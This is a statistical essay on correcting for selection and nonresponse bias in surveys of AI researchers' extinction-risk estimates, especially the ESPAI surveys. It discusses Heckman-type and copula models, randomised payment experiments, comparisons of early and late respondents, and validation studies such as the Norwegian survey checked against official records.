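None of the three datasets shows clear evidence of selection under the normal model, but all of them do under the Student-t model. Each analysis had at least one variable that appeared only in the selection equation, so the results depended on the assumed shape even with a candidate instrument. Ding considers the strong negative correlation in the HIV data more realistic, because people who are HIV-positive may refuse the test to hide their status. That is a sensible way to choose between the models, but it uses knowledge from outside the data, and nobody has comparable knowledge about the beliefs of people who stay out of AI safety.

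Heavier tails can also make a correction smaller. With three degrees of freedom, the Student-t version of λ falls from 3.87 to 2.91 as entry rises from 5% to 10%, about three times the drop in the normal model. The same difference between the two groups of entrants therefore implies a ρσ of 0.29, much lower than the normal model's 0.90. The correction is 1.11 log-odds instead of 1.86, and the estimated population average is 9.5% instead of 4.7%.

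Copula models are more flexible. A copula is a function that joins two separately chosen distributions and describes how they depend on each other. For instance, an analyst could assume that belief and entry are strongly related among very worried people but barely related among everyone else, or choose a distribution of beliefs with a long tail in one direction. Analysts can use this flexibility to test how much the answer depends on their assumptions. They can't choose between assumptions by fit alone, because copulas that fit the specialists equally well can imply very different beliefs among people who stayed out of the field.

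Azzalini and colleagues designed their model partly for answers that take only certain values, which suits surveys where most people say 0%, 1%, 5% or 10%. Zeros need no special treatment because the model gives 0% its own probability, like any other answer. The model has two parts: f(y), the share of the population who would give the answer y, and G(y), the chance that a person with that answer enters the sample. The survey data are only enough to estimate the product of f and G. For example, if 4 in every 1,000 graduates are specialists who answer 5%, it could be that 400 in every 1,000 would give that answer after specialist work and 1% of them enter the field, or that 40 would and 10% of them enter. An instrument shows how G changes between groups, but researchers still have to choose a formula to set the level of G unless nearly everyone in some group enters.

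Kim and Lee, and Pan and Zhang, prove that an analyst can estimate the effects of traits without an instrument or an assumed distribution, as long as the chance of entry depends on those traits in a sufficiently complicated way. For example, suppose that entry into AI safety peaks at around age 32, and that 24-year-olds and 44-year-olds both enter at a rate of 3%. Specialists of these two ages should then have the same selection bias. If the older ones average 0.4 lower in log-odds, age must lower the estimate by 0.02 a year. The analyst can subtract this effect from everyone's answer and use what is left to see how selection bias changes with the entry rate.

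But this shows only how the bias changes, not how large it is. Adding 1 to everyone's belief and subtracting 1 from the selection bias at every entry rate would leave all the predicted answers the same. Kim and Lee therefore set the constant in the outcome equation to zero instead of estimating it. This doesn't affect their own estimates of gender and racial gaps in American wages, because the constant cancels out of differences between groups. For AI risk, the method might show whether security engineers are more worried than mathematicians with the same chance of entering the field, but it can't turn the specialists' 25% into a figure for unselected experts.

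The straight-line assumption is also less convincing for beliefs than for wages. Kim and Lee argue that entry decisions can be complicated because they depend on many things, while a linear equation often describes the outcome well. But belief is a reason to enter AI safety, so belief and entry may depend on age in the same way. If people in their early thirties are the most worried about AI and therefore the most likely to enter the field, worry and entry both peak at the same age, and the method would attribute the peak in worry to selection. An analyst can check how entry varies with age, because everyone's career is on record, but would need answers from people who never entered the field to do the same for belief.

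## Using survey design to correct for who answers

Correcting for nonresponse is easier than correcting for who enters the field. A survey team has a list of everyone it invited, so it knows who didn't respond and can often look up where they work. It also controls some of the reasons people take part. For example, it can randomly choose who is offered $200 for answering and see the effect within weeks, whereas an experiment on career choice would take years.

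The bias from nonresponse may be smaller too. If 15% of invitees answer, λ is 1.55, compared with 2.67 for a field that 1% of the population enters. But even a perfect correction recovers only the average among people on the list, who in ESPAI's case had already chosen to work in AI.

### How ESPAI recruited its respondents

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names from publications and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 8% of the addresses failed, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people (15%) answered. Grace and colleagues sent an advance notice, an invitation and at least four reminders, and offered $50 or an equivalent reward for a survey that took about 16 minutes. The invitation gave the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, though it linked to earlier rounds and named some of the organisers.

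Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. In AI Impacts's FAQ, Katja Grace, who has led every round of ESPAI, works through a pessimistic case in which the least worried 5% dropped out and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. So dropouts can't have had a large effect on the median, but this calculation doesn't cover the 85% who never answered.

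To learn about them, the team looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents.

| Group | Response rate, relative to the overall rate | Answers from those who responded |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% | Median extinction risk of 5%, the same as in academia |
| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | Little difference from others |
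| People in Asia | 84% | Median extinction risk of 10% among those with Asian undergraduate degrees, against 5% for Europe and North America |

These differences can't have distorted the results much. Women were only about a tenth of the people invited. Even if their average estimate were 10 percentage points below men's, their low response rate would raise the overall average by only about 0.3 points. Respondents from Asia gave higher estimates, so having too few of them would lower the overall estimates slightly. However, the comparison covers only recorded traits, so, like reweighting, it can't account for differences in unrecorded ones.

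AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, which might have provided better evidence, but the results don't appear to be out. Grace replied in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, a forum thread from July 2025, that they should be out soon, and the FAQ still describes them as coming soon.

### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Grace thinks that worried people are probably not inflating the estimates much. Her best evidence is that respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of extinction risk of 5%, the same as the whole sample. These respondents are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because of a subject they had barely thought about. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought about it "a great deal", which limits how many could have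 been AI safety researchers.

This is good evidence that the 5% median wasn't produced by people strongly worried about AI risk. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, because among people who had thought little about the subject, those who answered may still differ from those who didn't. Because so many people choose round numbers, the median can also stay at 5% even when the mean changes by several points.

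Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%. Grace and colleagues also report that 71% of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The 71% is hard to believe because the same paper reports a median of 5% for this group on the same question, which is impossible if most of its members answered above 10%.

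Some of the survey's critics did not answer it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many people who dislike the framing also think the risk is low, refusals like his would push the survey's risk estimates upwards.

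However, there can't have been many of these refusals. According to Grace, about 15% of the people who looked at the questions, roughly 490, left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all 490 would have answered 0%, the true median would be the answer now at about the 41st percentile. That is not far below the 45th percentile, where the answer is still 5%.

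Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not take the ESPAI survey. She ignores emails from strangers who ask her to do more work, and she guessed that the survey would attract more junior people. The low response rate among highly cited researchers supports her guess. But junior researchers may not be more worried than senior ones, and ESPAI found little relationship between citations and forecasts. Mitchell also complained that ESPAI leaves out AI ethics conferences. A higher response rate would not fix this, because it results from the choice of target population.

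A third critic, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. His case suggests that nonresponse bias could grow from one round to the next, as researchers learn what the survey contains and those who dislike it stop answering. The median has stayed at 5% since 2016, which is some evidence against a large shift of this kind.

In 2024, AI Impacts offered people who declined its survey a link to explain why. Only 12 of the tens of thousands invited used it. Two gave reasons related to their opinions, such as not wanting to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems. Grace notes that this could suggest something like 10% of nonrespondents stay away because of their views, although she thinks that unlikely. The 95% confidence interval for two out of 12 is about 2% to 48%, and people who explain a refusal probably differ from other nonrespondents.

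The direction of the bias is unclear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys like ESPAI may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. But researchers can be optimistic about what AI can do and still worry about where it leads. People who expect AI to transform the world may be more eager to answer a survey about its future, and may also give higher probabilities to both very good and very bad outcomes.

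### Two other surveys of AI authors

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) provides some evidence for that connection. In its 2024 survey, 5% of the researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. A survey that attracts people who believe in powerful AI could therefore over-represent worry about extinction, even if its invitation doesn't mention extinction.

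The team emailed 99,516 AI preprint authors, sent two reminders and offered no payment. Of those emailed, 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 remained in the analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues give the response rate as 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, while Grace gives it as 4%, which counts only those in the analysis. The closest comparison with ESPAI is the share of people who finished, which was about 5% in this survey and 14% in ESPAI. ESPAI sent more reminders and also offered payment, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to payment.

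Only about 3% of the answers to an open question about people's biggest worry concerned existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention that AI safety receives. It doesn't show that ESPAI's 5% median is too high, because someone can put the risk of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation. ESPAI's own respondents were most concerned about false information, which 86% said deserved substantial or extreme concern.

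In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) got a higher response rate by contacting fewer people. They contacted 2,652 authors from two leading conferences in 2019, and 20% replied. Respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of a researcher's publications and citations) than nonrespondents and were more likely to work in academia. ESPAI found the same pattern, so future surveys of AI authors will probably underrepresent senior researchers and people in industry.

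Their respondents gave a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5% in the ESPAI rounds before and after. Less nonresponse bias could explain the lower median, but so could the different definition of human-level AI or the smaller sample.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI, and 84 replied. The 2016 answers of those who didn't reply are on record, which allows an unusually direct test. If the people who replied had been more worried in 2016 than those who didn't, that would be evidence that worry affects response. Zhang and colleagues compared the two groups' demographics and found that people with Asian undergraduate degrees were less likely to reply. Comparing the two groups' 2016 risk estimates would take little extra work, but it would provide no information about people who have never answered a survey.

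### Logos, reminders and a small pilot

An instrument for nonresponse has to change who answers without changing what they would say. AI Impacts has varied several things that might qualify.

In 2022, Grace sent survey invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Response rates before reminders were 8% to 9% whichever logos she used. She describes this as an attempt to raise the response rate rather than a careful experiment. She sent small batches one after another, changed other parts of the email at the same time, and favoured the versions that seemed to be working.

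Logos would make a poor instrument even in a proper experiment because they barely change the response rate. They might also attract some people and put others off. If the institute's logo drew in 50 worried researchers and repelled 50 sceptics, the response rate would stay the same but the average answer would rise. So similar response rates are only weak evidence that the logos didn't affect who answered.

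Reminders have a much larger effect. In Grace's experience, they roughly double the response rate, to about 17%. But ESPAI sent them to everyone, so there was no comparison group. A future survey could randomly assign some people to get one reminder and others five. The extra reminders would probably have little direct effect on beliefs, though they might annoy people into answering carelessly.

In October 2023, the ESPAI team ran one randomised payment experiment, offering $50 to a random 5% of its email list and nothing to another random 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team soon extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. This was sensible for raising participation, but it meant the two groups faced different offers for only a few days.

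The groups were also too small to measure selection. Suppose the pilot had produced 150 paid and 80 unpaid answers to the same extinction question. ESPAI's answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 3.2 points, which is larger than plausible differences.

### A randomised payment experiment

Grace suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect. A team with 18,000 working addresses, about as many as ESPAI had, could do it like this:

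1. Record each person's sector, region, sex and citation count from public sources.
2. Randomly assign 12,000 people to an unpaid invitation and 6,000 to one that offers $200, keeping the two groups similar on those traits.
3. Send both groups otherwise identical emails on the same days, and ask everyone the same extinction question. (ESPAI split its respondents between three versions, which leaves fewer answers to each.)
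4. Calculate the response rate and the average answer in each group.
5. Use the difference between the groups to estimate the average among everyone invited.

To plan the sample size, we can assume that 8% of the unpaid group and 30% of the paid group answer. The first rate is close to the share who started O'Donovan and colleagues' unpaid survey. The second is a guess, and a small pilot should check it. These rates give 960 unpaid and 1,800 paid answers, with λ values of 1.858 and 1.159, respectively.

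The calculation uses ordinary percentages, so answers of 0% cause no trouble. It assumes, as in the two-step method, that the average estimate changes linearly with unrecorded willingness to answer. Suppose the true average among everyone invited is 12% and ρσ is 2.7 percentage points. These values would give an average of 16.2% at a 15% response rate, which is what ESPAI found in 2023. The two groups' averages are then

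unpaid: 12 + 2.7 × 1.858 = 17.0%

$200: 12 + 2.7 × 1.159 = 15.1%.

Working backwards from the two averages, as in the earlier example of field entry, gives

average of everyone invited = 2.66 × (average of the $200 group) − 1.66 × (average of the unpaid group).

With a standard deviation of 23 points, the standard error of this estimate is

√((2.66 × 23 / √1,800)² + (1.66 × 23 / √960)²) ≈ 1.9 points.

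The 95% interval would run from about 8.3% to 15.7%, which is precise enough to be useful and far more precise than an analyst could expect with field entry. The payments would cost $360,000, compared with the roughly $100,000 that Grace mentions for ESPAI.

Proving that there is any selection bias would be harder. The two groups' averages differ by only 1.9 points, and this experiment would have little better than an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For an 80% chance with equal numbers of answers, each group would need

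2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 23² / 1.89² ≈ 2,300 answers.

At the assumed response rates, that means inviting about 36,000 people, twice as many as ESPAI could reach. A bias worth correcting can therefore be hard to detect. In this example, a selection correlation of only about 0.12 raises the average from 12% to 16.2%.

The result depends heavily on how much payment raises the response rate. The next table keeps the same 18,000 invitations and the unpaid group's 8% response rate.

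| Response rate in the paid group | Paid answers | 95% interval if the true average is 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 900 | 0.2% to 23.8% |
| 30% | 1,800 | 8.3% to 15.7% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 10.2% to 13.8% |

Money could still fail as an instrument, because people who receive $200 may think harder about their answers or feel they ought to agree with what they take to be the sponsor's view. A team can test for this with a surprise bonus. After people accept the unpaid invitation, but before they see the questions, the team tells a random half that they will receive $200. Everyone in this comparison agreed to take part without pay, so a difference in their answers would have to come from the money. The bonus group's answers should be left out of the main comparison.

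A large payment might also put off a few people, such as those who suspect a scam or whose employers forbid outside payments. Offering a charitable donation instead, as ESPAI did, would help with the second group. Unequal pay may seem unfair, but the team could pay everyone the higher amount after the survey closes, as long as nobody knows this in advance.

A $200 payment also means more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer at an AI company. If the payment brings in mostly students, the correction will use students' beliefs to estimate what the missing engineers think. The team should therefore estimate the correction separately for academia and industry, and might offer people in industry more. Payment can't persuade researchers who never open the email. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb, 2025) describes a Norwegian study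 that combined randomised payments with repeated contact attempts, which allows the correction to account for more than one kind of reluctance to respond.

### Comparing early and late respondents

Harris and colleagues developed a method for surveys that use reminders but not randomised payments. It assumes that people who answer only after several reminders are more reluctant than those who answer at once. If late respondents are less worried than early ones, the method implies that people who never answer are less worried still.

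For example, suppose 8.5% of the people invited answer the first email, and their answers average 16.9%. Reminders raise the response rate to 17%, and the late respondents' answers average 15.1%. Under the same normal model, λ falls from 1.83 to 1.49, and the estimated average is 12.0% among everyone invited and 11.2% among those who never answered.

Harris and colleagues applied the method to a survey of students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison with a 16% response rate, close to ESPAI's. Among respondents, the share who intended to become entrepreneurs was 20 percentage points higher for men than for women. The correction reduced the gap to 15 points. Men who wanted to be entrepreneurs were more likely to answer than other men, but the opposite was true of women. Selection might similarly differ between academic and industry researchers, so an analyst shouldn't assume the same correlation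 for both groups.

With three or more contact attempts, the analyst can partly check the method by fitting the model to the first two groups of respondents and comparing its predictions for later groups with their actual answers. The method passed this test in the student survey. But the test covers only people who eventually answered, and most people never do.

Those people may have different reasons for not answering. Late respondents are often busy, and a fifth reminder might have reached Mitchell at a less busy time. Dietterich had read the questions and objected to them, so more reminders would probably not have changed his mind. Late respondents are a reasonable guide to nonrespondents' beliefs if most nonrespondents are busy, but the correction could be much too small if many of them object to the survey.

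The method also assumes that nobody's answer changes while the survey is open, which is a strong assumption for beliefs about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey open from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about a benchmark, run by the organisation METR, of how long a software task AI models can complete. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, METR added a model that could do tasks of just over three hours. The median expert forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, so people who answered in the last few days could have known that a model had already almost reached that length.

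That question was about AI progress, but similar news could change estimates of extinction risk. In the example above, suppose news during the survey raised every late answer by one percentage point. Late respondents would then average 16.1% instead of 15.1%, and the corrected average would rise from 12.0% to 14.7%. If the news raised late answers by about 1.8 points, the survey would appear to have no selection bias. The check on later groups might not reveal the problem if opinion moved steadily.

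ESPAI 2023 was open for only two weeks, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Harris and colleagues advise asking about facts that don't change, such as whether someone had fallen ill by a certain date. This approach doesn't work well for beliefs, because people can't easily say what they would have answered before they heard some news.

A better solution, which would cost almost nothing, is to stagger the invitations. The team could randomly choose half the list to receive the first email two weeks after the rest. On each day of the third week, some people would be answering their first email while others were answering their last reminder. Both groups would have seen the same news, so a difference between their answers would more likely reflect reluctance to respond.

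### Measuring reluctance directly

A survey can try to record how willingly each respondent takes part. Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, use such a measure as a stand-in for reluctance. Their model orders respondents from most to least willing, with nonrespondents in a final category beyond them. It estimates how answers change along this scale and extends the pattern to the nonrespondents. The method needs no instrument, but it assumes joint normality.

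They tested it on about 3,000 respondents to the 2024 American National Election Study, using each person's rating of the interview to measure reluctance. They assumed that 65% of the people invited had not responded. The correlation between reluctance and the answers varied greatly between questions. A positive correlation means that more reluctant people tended towards the answer in the second column.

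| Question | More reluctant people tended to say | Estimated correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | Less satisfied | 0.47 (0.42 to 0.53) |
| Importance of religion | Less important | 0.26 (0.19 to 0.33) |
| Unemployment | Getting worse | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.26) |
| National economy | Getting worse | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.21) |
| Trust in the media | No clear difference | 0.05 (−0.02 to 0.12) |
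| Death penalty | No clear difference | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |
| Importance of abortion | No clear difference | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.05) |
| Accuracy of vote counts | No clear difference | −0.05 (−0.12 to 0.02) |

For life satisfaction, the correction raised the share of people who were not at all satisfied from 2% to 15%. Nonresponse may not explain all of this increase. Unhappy people may give low ratings to most things, including interviews, whether or not they are reluctant to take part. The model would treat those low interview ratings as a sign of reluctance. Lafférs and colleagues present the result as an illustration, not a definitive estimate.

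The same problem would be worse in a survey about AI risk. A sceptic who finds the extinction question silly will probably rate the survey badly. But ESPAI's invitation didn't mention extinction, so that dislike could hardly have affected most people's decision to take part. An analyst who used the rating would conclude that nonrespondents are sceptical, even though the data showed only that sceptics disliked the questions.

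A good measure of AI researchers' reluctance to respond should not depend on the survey's content. Before any question about AI, the first page could ask how many survey invitations people accepted in the past year. People who rarely accept invitations are probably more like nonrespondents than people who always accept them, although some may have refused other surveys for reasons that don't apply to this one.

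The correlations from the election study show roughly how much self-selection could shift the estimate. Suppose researchers' beliefs have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, and treat ESPAI's median of 5% as its respondents' average log-odds converted back to a probability. With a 15% response rate, a correlation of 0.14 between willingness to answer and worry would mean that the figure for everyone invited was about 3.7%. A correlation of 0.47 would reduce it to 1.7%, while a correlation of −0.47 would raise it to about 14%. Nobody has estimated this correlation for AI researchers, and the results from the eight questions vary too much for any of them to be a sensible default.

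## How selection corrections performed when the truth was known

No record exists of what AI researchers who ignore surveys believe, so nobody can check a corrected estimate of their views. When a survey asks about facts, such as whether someone has a job, government records sometimes give the true answer for everyone invited. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues used such records in *Selection in Surveys* (2021) to test several corrections, including Heckman's. The corrections gave either very wide ranges or wrong answers.

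### A survey with official records

In April 2020, Norway's statistics agency invited a random sample of 10,000 adults to a survey about work during the COVID-19 lockdown. Dutz and colleagues analysed the 92% who received an online version. Each person had a randomly assigned chance, from zero to 10%, of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 for taking part. Of those with no chance of winning, 45.7% took part, compared with 51.6% of those with a 7% or 10% chance.

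The agency had employment and earnings records for everyone it invited. Dutz and colleagues used these records for the participants too, so inaccurate answers can't explain the differences in the table.

| Group | Employed before lockdown | Monthly earnings before lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone invited | 56.7% | $3,096 |
| Participants offered no payment | 62.9% | $3,667 |
| Participants offered the highest payments | 67.5% | $4,030 |

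The payments raised participation but made the sample less representative. Reweighting by age, sex, schooling and immigration status helped only a little. It lowered the employment figure among participants paid the most to take part to 64.1%, still seven points too high, and made some other results worse. For example, 9.1% of everyone invited lost their job in the lockdown. Among the participants paid the most, the figure was 11.2%, and reweighting raised it to 13.7%. Machine-learning versions of reweighting also left substantial bias.

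### Why Heckman's model gave 83%

Out of every 1,000 people offered no payment, 457 took part, and about 287 of them had jobs. Out of every 1,000 offered the highest payments, 516 took part, and about 348 of them had jobs. The highest payments therefore brought in 59 more participants per 1,000 but 61 more employed participants. The payments can't have attracted more employed people than people in total, so sampling error must explain part of this result, but it suggests that nearly everyone they attracted was employed.

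In Heckman's model, this pattern implies that reluctant people are more likely to have jobs, and that people who refused even the highest payments are even more likely to have them. The model estimated employment at 83%, and a version that replaced the normal curve with a straight line estimated it at 77%. Across all payment groups, 65% of participants were employed, so the uncorrected estimate was wrong by 8 points, compared with 26 for Heckman's correction.

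An estimate of 83% is about as high as the data allow. If all 543 nonparticipants in the unpaid group had jobs, total employment would be (287 + 543) / 1,000, or 83%. According to official records, only about 52% of those nonparticipants had jobs.

The payments were also a weak instrument. The values of λ in the two groups are 0.868 and 0.773, and the method used earlier for field entry gives

population average = 9.1 × (average with the highest payments) − 8.1 × (average with no payment) ≈ 105%.

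Dutz and colleagues avoided impossible answers like this by using versions of the models that keep employment between 0% and 100%. The standard errors of the two averages are 1.8 and 1.2 points, so the 105% estimate has a standard error of about 19 points. The true figure is about 2.5 standard errors lower. Chance may have contributed to the failure, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

### Active and passive nonresponse

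Dutz and colleagues suggest two reasons why people didn't take part. Active nonparticipants saw the invitation and declined it, while passive nonparticipants never saw it. A payment can sway only active nonparticipants, but reminders can reach some of the passive ones.

To separate the two, Dutz and colleagues compared people who answered before and after the last major reminder, on 27 April.

| When the person takes part | Share of people invited | Employed before lockdown | Monthly earnings before lockdown |
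|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reminder, even without payment | 38% | 65% | $3,746 |
| Before the reminder, but only with a high payment | 5% | 92% | $6,766 |
| After the reminder, even without payment | 7% | 55% | $3,244 |
| Never | 48% | Not observed | Not observed |

(Another 1% would take part only after the reminder and with a high payment, too few to say much about.)

People attracted by payments were more likely to have jobs than those who answered early without payment, while those who answered after the reminder were less likely to have jobs. Perhaps people with demanding jobs saw the email and thought the payment too small, while people with weaker ties to work checked their email less often. Dutz and colleagues could not observe who had seen an invitation, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. The 92% estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 20 percentage points.

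The reminders would have given a much better correction than the payments. Harris and colleagues' method of comparing early and late respondents, applied to the unpaid group under the same normal model, gives

population average = 1.26 × (late average) − 0.26 × (early average).

This comes to about 52% for employment, with a margin of error of about 7 points, and about $3,100 for earnings, with a margin of about $630. Both are close to the truth, but the near-perfect match for earnings is partly luck, given its margin of error.

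Two reasonable instruments in the same survey therefore gave employment rates of 83% and 52%. Official records show that 52% is closer to the truth, but an analyst of AI researchers' beliefs would have no such records and might have only randomised payments as an instrument.

### A model with two kinds of reluctance

Dutz and colleagues proposed a model in which a person takes part only if they see the invitation and find the payment sufficient. It divides people into nine groups by when they see the invitation (before the reminder, after it, or never) and what they require to take part (no payment, a high payment, or more than the survey offers). The analyst can learn the average for four of these groups from the survey, but has to extrapolate to the other five.

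Separating the two kinds of reluctance does not narrow the range of possible answers by itself. Dutz and colleagues had to add assumptions:

- Whether people see the invitation is unrelated to how much payment they require. A statistical test found no evidence against this.
- 40% of the people invited never saw the invitation. This figure came from the judgement of the agency's survey researchers.
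- The two kinds of reluctance have separate effects on the outcome, which add together.
- People who require more payment have higher earnings and employment, and people who see the invitation later have lower earnings and employment, as in the groups the survey could observe.

If 40% of invitees never saw the invitation, then 76% of those who saw it took part without payment, and 86% took part with the highest payments. The true share who missed it can't be much higher than 40%, because at 48% nearly everyone who saw an offer of high payment would have had to accept it. Results were similar for values between 32% and 48%.

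With these assumptions, the model's ranges contained the true value for five of the six outcomes Dutz and colleagues examined, while comparable ranges from a model with only one kind of reluctance contained it for none. For earnings before the lockdown, the simpler model gave a range of $5,813 to $8,463, but the true figure was $3,096.

Dutz and colleagues then narrowed the ranges by assuming that the outcome changes along a straight line as people require more payment.

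| Outcome | Official records | Participants, uncorrected | Two-part model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings before lockdown | $3,096 | $3,795 | $4,171 to $4,376 |
| Monthly earnings after lockdown | $2,981 | $3,680 | $2,342 to $3,546 |
| Lost more than 20% of earnings | 14.8% or 16.2% | 14% | 16.5% |

Dutz and colleagues describe these results as close to the truth, but the uncorrected average was closer for earnings before the lockdown. The result for large losses is hard to judge because the paper's text gives the true share as 16.2%, while its appendix gives 14.8%. The model clearly outperformed the other corrections but was not always better than no correction. It was designed to solve a problem found in this same survey, so a new survey would be a harder test.

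These figures come from the October 2022 revision. Dutz and colleagues still report in the abstract of their July 2025 version that the two-part model came closer to the truth than the other methods.

Like Harris and colleagues' method, the model assumes that nobody's answer changes while the survey is open. Dutz and colleagues consider this reasonable for facts about the past, such as earnings before the lockdown, but less so for answers influenced by attitudes or by beliefs about current or future events. An AI survey using this model would therefore need staggered invitations.

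ESPAI's nonrespondents probably include both people who missed the invitation and people who chose not to take part. Dietterich read the questions and declined, but only about 3% of the people who didn't answer in 2023 had looked at the questions. The others may have missed the email, ignored it or decided against taking part after reading it. Survey teams could ask late respondents whether they remember the first invitation, to estimate roughly how many people miss it.

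### Interviewers as instruments in HIV surveys

Researchers have used Heckman-type models extensively to correct surveys of HIV in Africa, in which interviewers visit households and ask people to take a blood test. *Adjusting HIV prevalence estimates for non-participation* points to evidence that people who know or suspect they are HIV-positive are more likely to refuse. The share of positive tests would then be lower than the true prevalence.

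The usual instrument is the interviewer, because some interviewers are better at persuading people to take an HIV test but none can change whether someone already has HIV. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* argues that the survey's design mostly determines which interviewer visits whom, so the assignment should be unrelated to people's characteristics.

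This kind of correction usually raises the estimates. In *National HIV prevalence estimates for sub-Saharan Africa*, it did so for men in 10 of 12 surveys and for women in 11 of 12. Clark and Houle (2014), in *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models*, reproduced an earlier correction for Zambia and found the results fairly robust to changes in how they specified the model.

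*Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* (Palma, Marra and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to surveys of 142,706 people in seven countries. Interviewers' consent rates varied from 60% to 100%, a far wider range than the Norwegian payments produced. When an interviewer persuades nearly everyone, few people are missing, so that interviewer's results need little correction.

The size of the correction varied a lot between countries. Among men, the estimated HIV rate was 3.8% with reweighting and 7.9% with the selection model in Tanzania, 19.3% and 24.3% in Lesotho, and 4.2% and 4.7% in Uganda.

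If HIV-positive people refuse testing more often, interviewers with higher consent rates should find a higher share of positive tests. Palma and colleagues found a significant relationship like this in Eswatini, Zambia and Zimbabwe, but not in Tanzania or Lesotho, where the corrections for men were largest. Those two corrections may therefore depend heavily on the assumed relationship between refusal and HIV, which Palma and colleagues chose from 19 options by how well each fitted the data. The comparison doesn't prove that the corrections are wrong, because it doesn't adjust for differences between the places where interviewers worked.

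*Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* compares two instruments in one survey. Of the women who took the HIV test, 27% were positive.

| Instrument | Normal model (95% interval) | Copula model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer | 35% (31% to 39%) | 37% (33% to 41%) |
| Gift voucher | 33% (23% to 42%) | 39% (31% to 47%) |

The agreement between the two instruments is encouraging, especially since payments and reminders gave such different results in Norway. It isn't conclusive, because the voucher's intervals are wide and both instruments could miss the same people, such as those who were never at home.

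None of these studies compared its corrected figures with a known HIV rate. The evidence about why people refuse supports the direction of the corrections but not their size, and for AI researchers even the direction is uncertain.

### A correction that matched the records

Corrections are most likely to work when researchers have recorded the causes of selection. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) describes an experiment with a follow-up survey of job seekers. The researchers invited people partly according to how much they had engaged with an earlier survey, then used reweighting and machine learning to correct for who took part.

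Researchers tested the correction on outcomes that official records covered for everyone in the experiment, using only a subsample selected in the same way as the survey's respondents. The results were very close to those from the full records. Knowing how they had chosen whom to invite probably helped. However, the survey also measured beliefs about the job market, and a correction that works for recorded outcomes may not work for beliefs.

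Heckman-type corrections also do well in simulations that satisfy their assumptions. Lafférs and colleagues, for example, found that their method recovered the true answers with little bias in simulated surveys. Such simulations show that the calculations work, but not whether real nonrespondents behave as the model assumes.

### How a tiny correlation can cause a large error

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared surveys about COVID-19 vaccination with official counts. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week, and by May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos poll with about 1,000 responses per round was off by about 4 points.

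Bradley and colleagues explain these errors with a measure called the data defect correlation. This is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's answer and whether that answer is in the data. The error of a survey's average is

error = data defect correlation × √((N − n) / n) × σ,

where N is the size of the population, n is the number of answers and σ is the standard deviation of the answer across the population.

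In March 2021, the Facebook survey put vaccination at 46%, while the official figure was 35.2%. With 250,000 answers from about 255 million adults, the square root is 31.9. For a yes-or-no answer, σ is √(0.352 × 0.648), or 0.478. Ignoring the survey's weights, the data defect correlation is therefore

0.108 / (31.9 × 0.478) ≈ 0.007.

This small correlation caused an error of 11 points. A random sample of 20 people has a standard error of about the same size (0.478 / √20), so the quarter of a million answers were about as accurate as 20 answers from people chosen at random. Bradley and colleagues calculate that by April the survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

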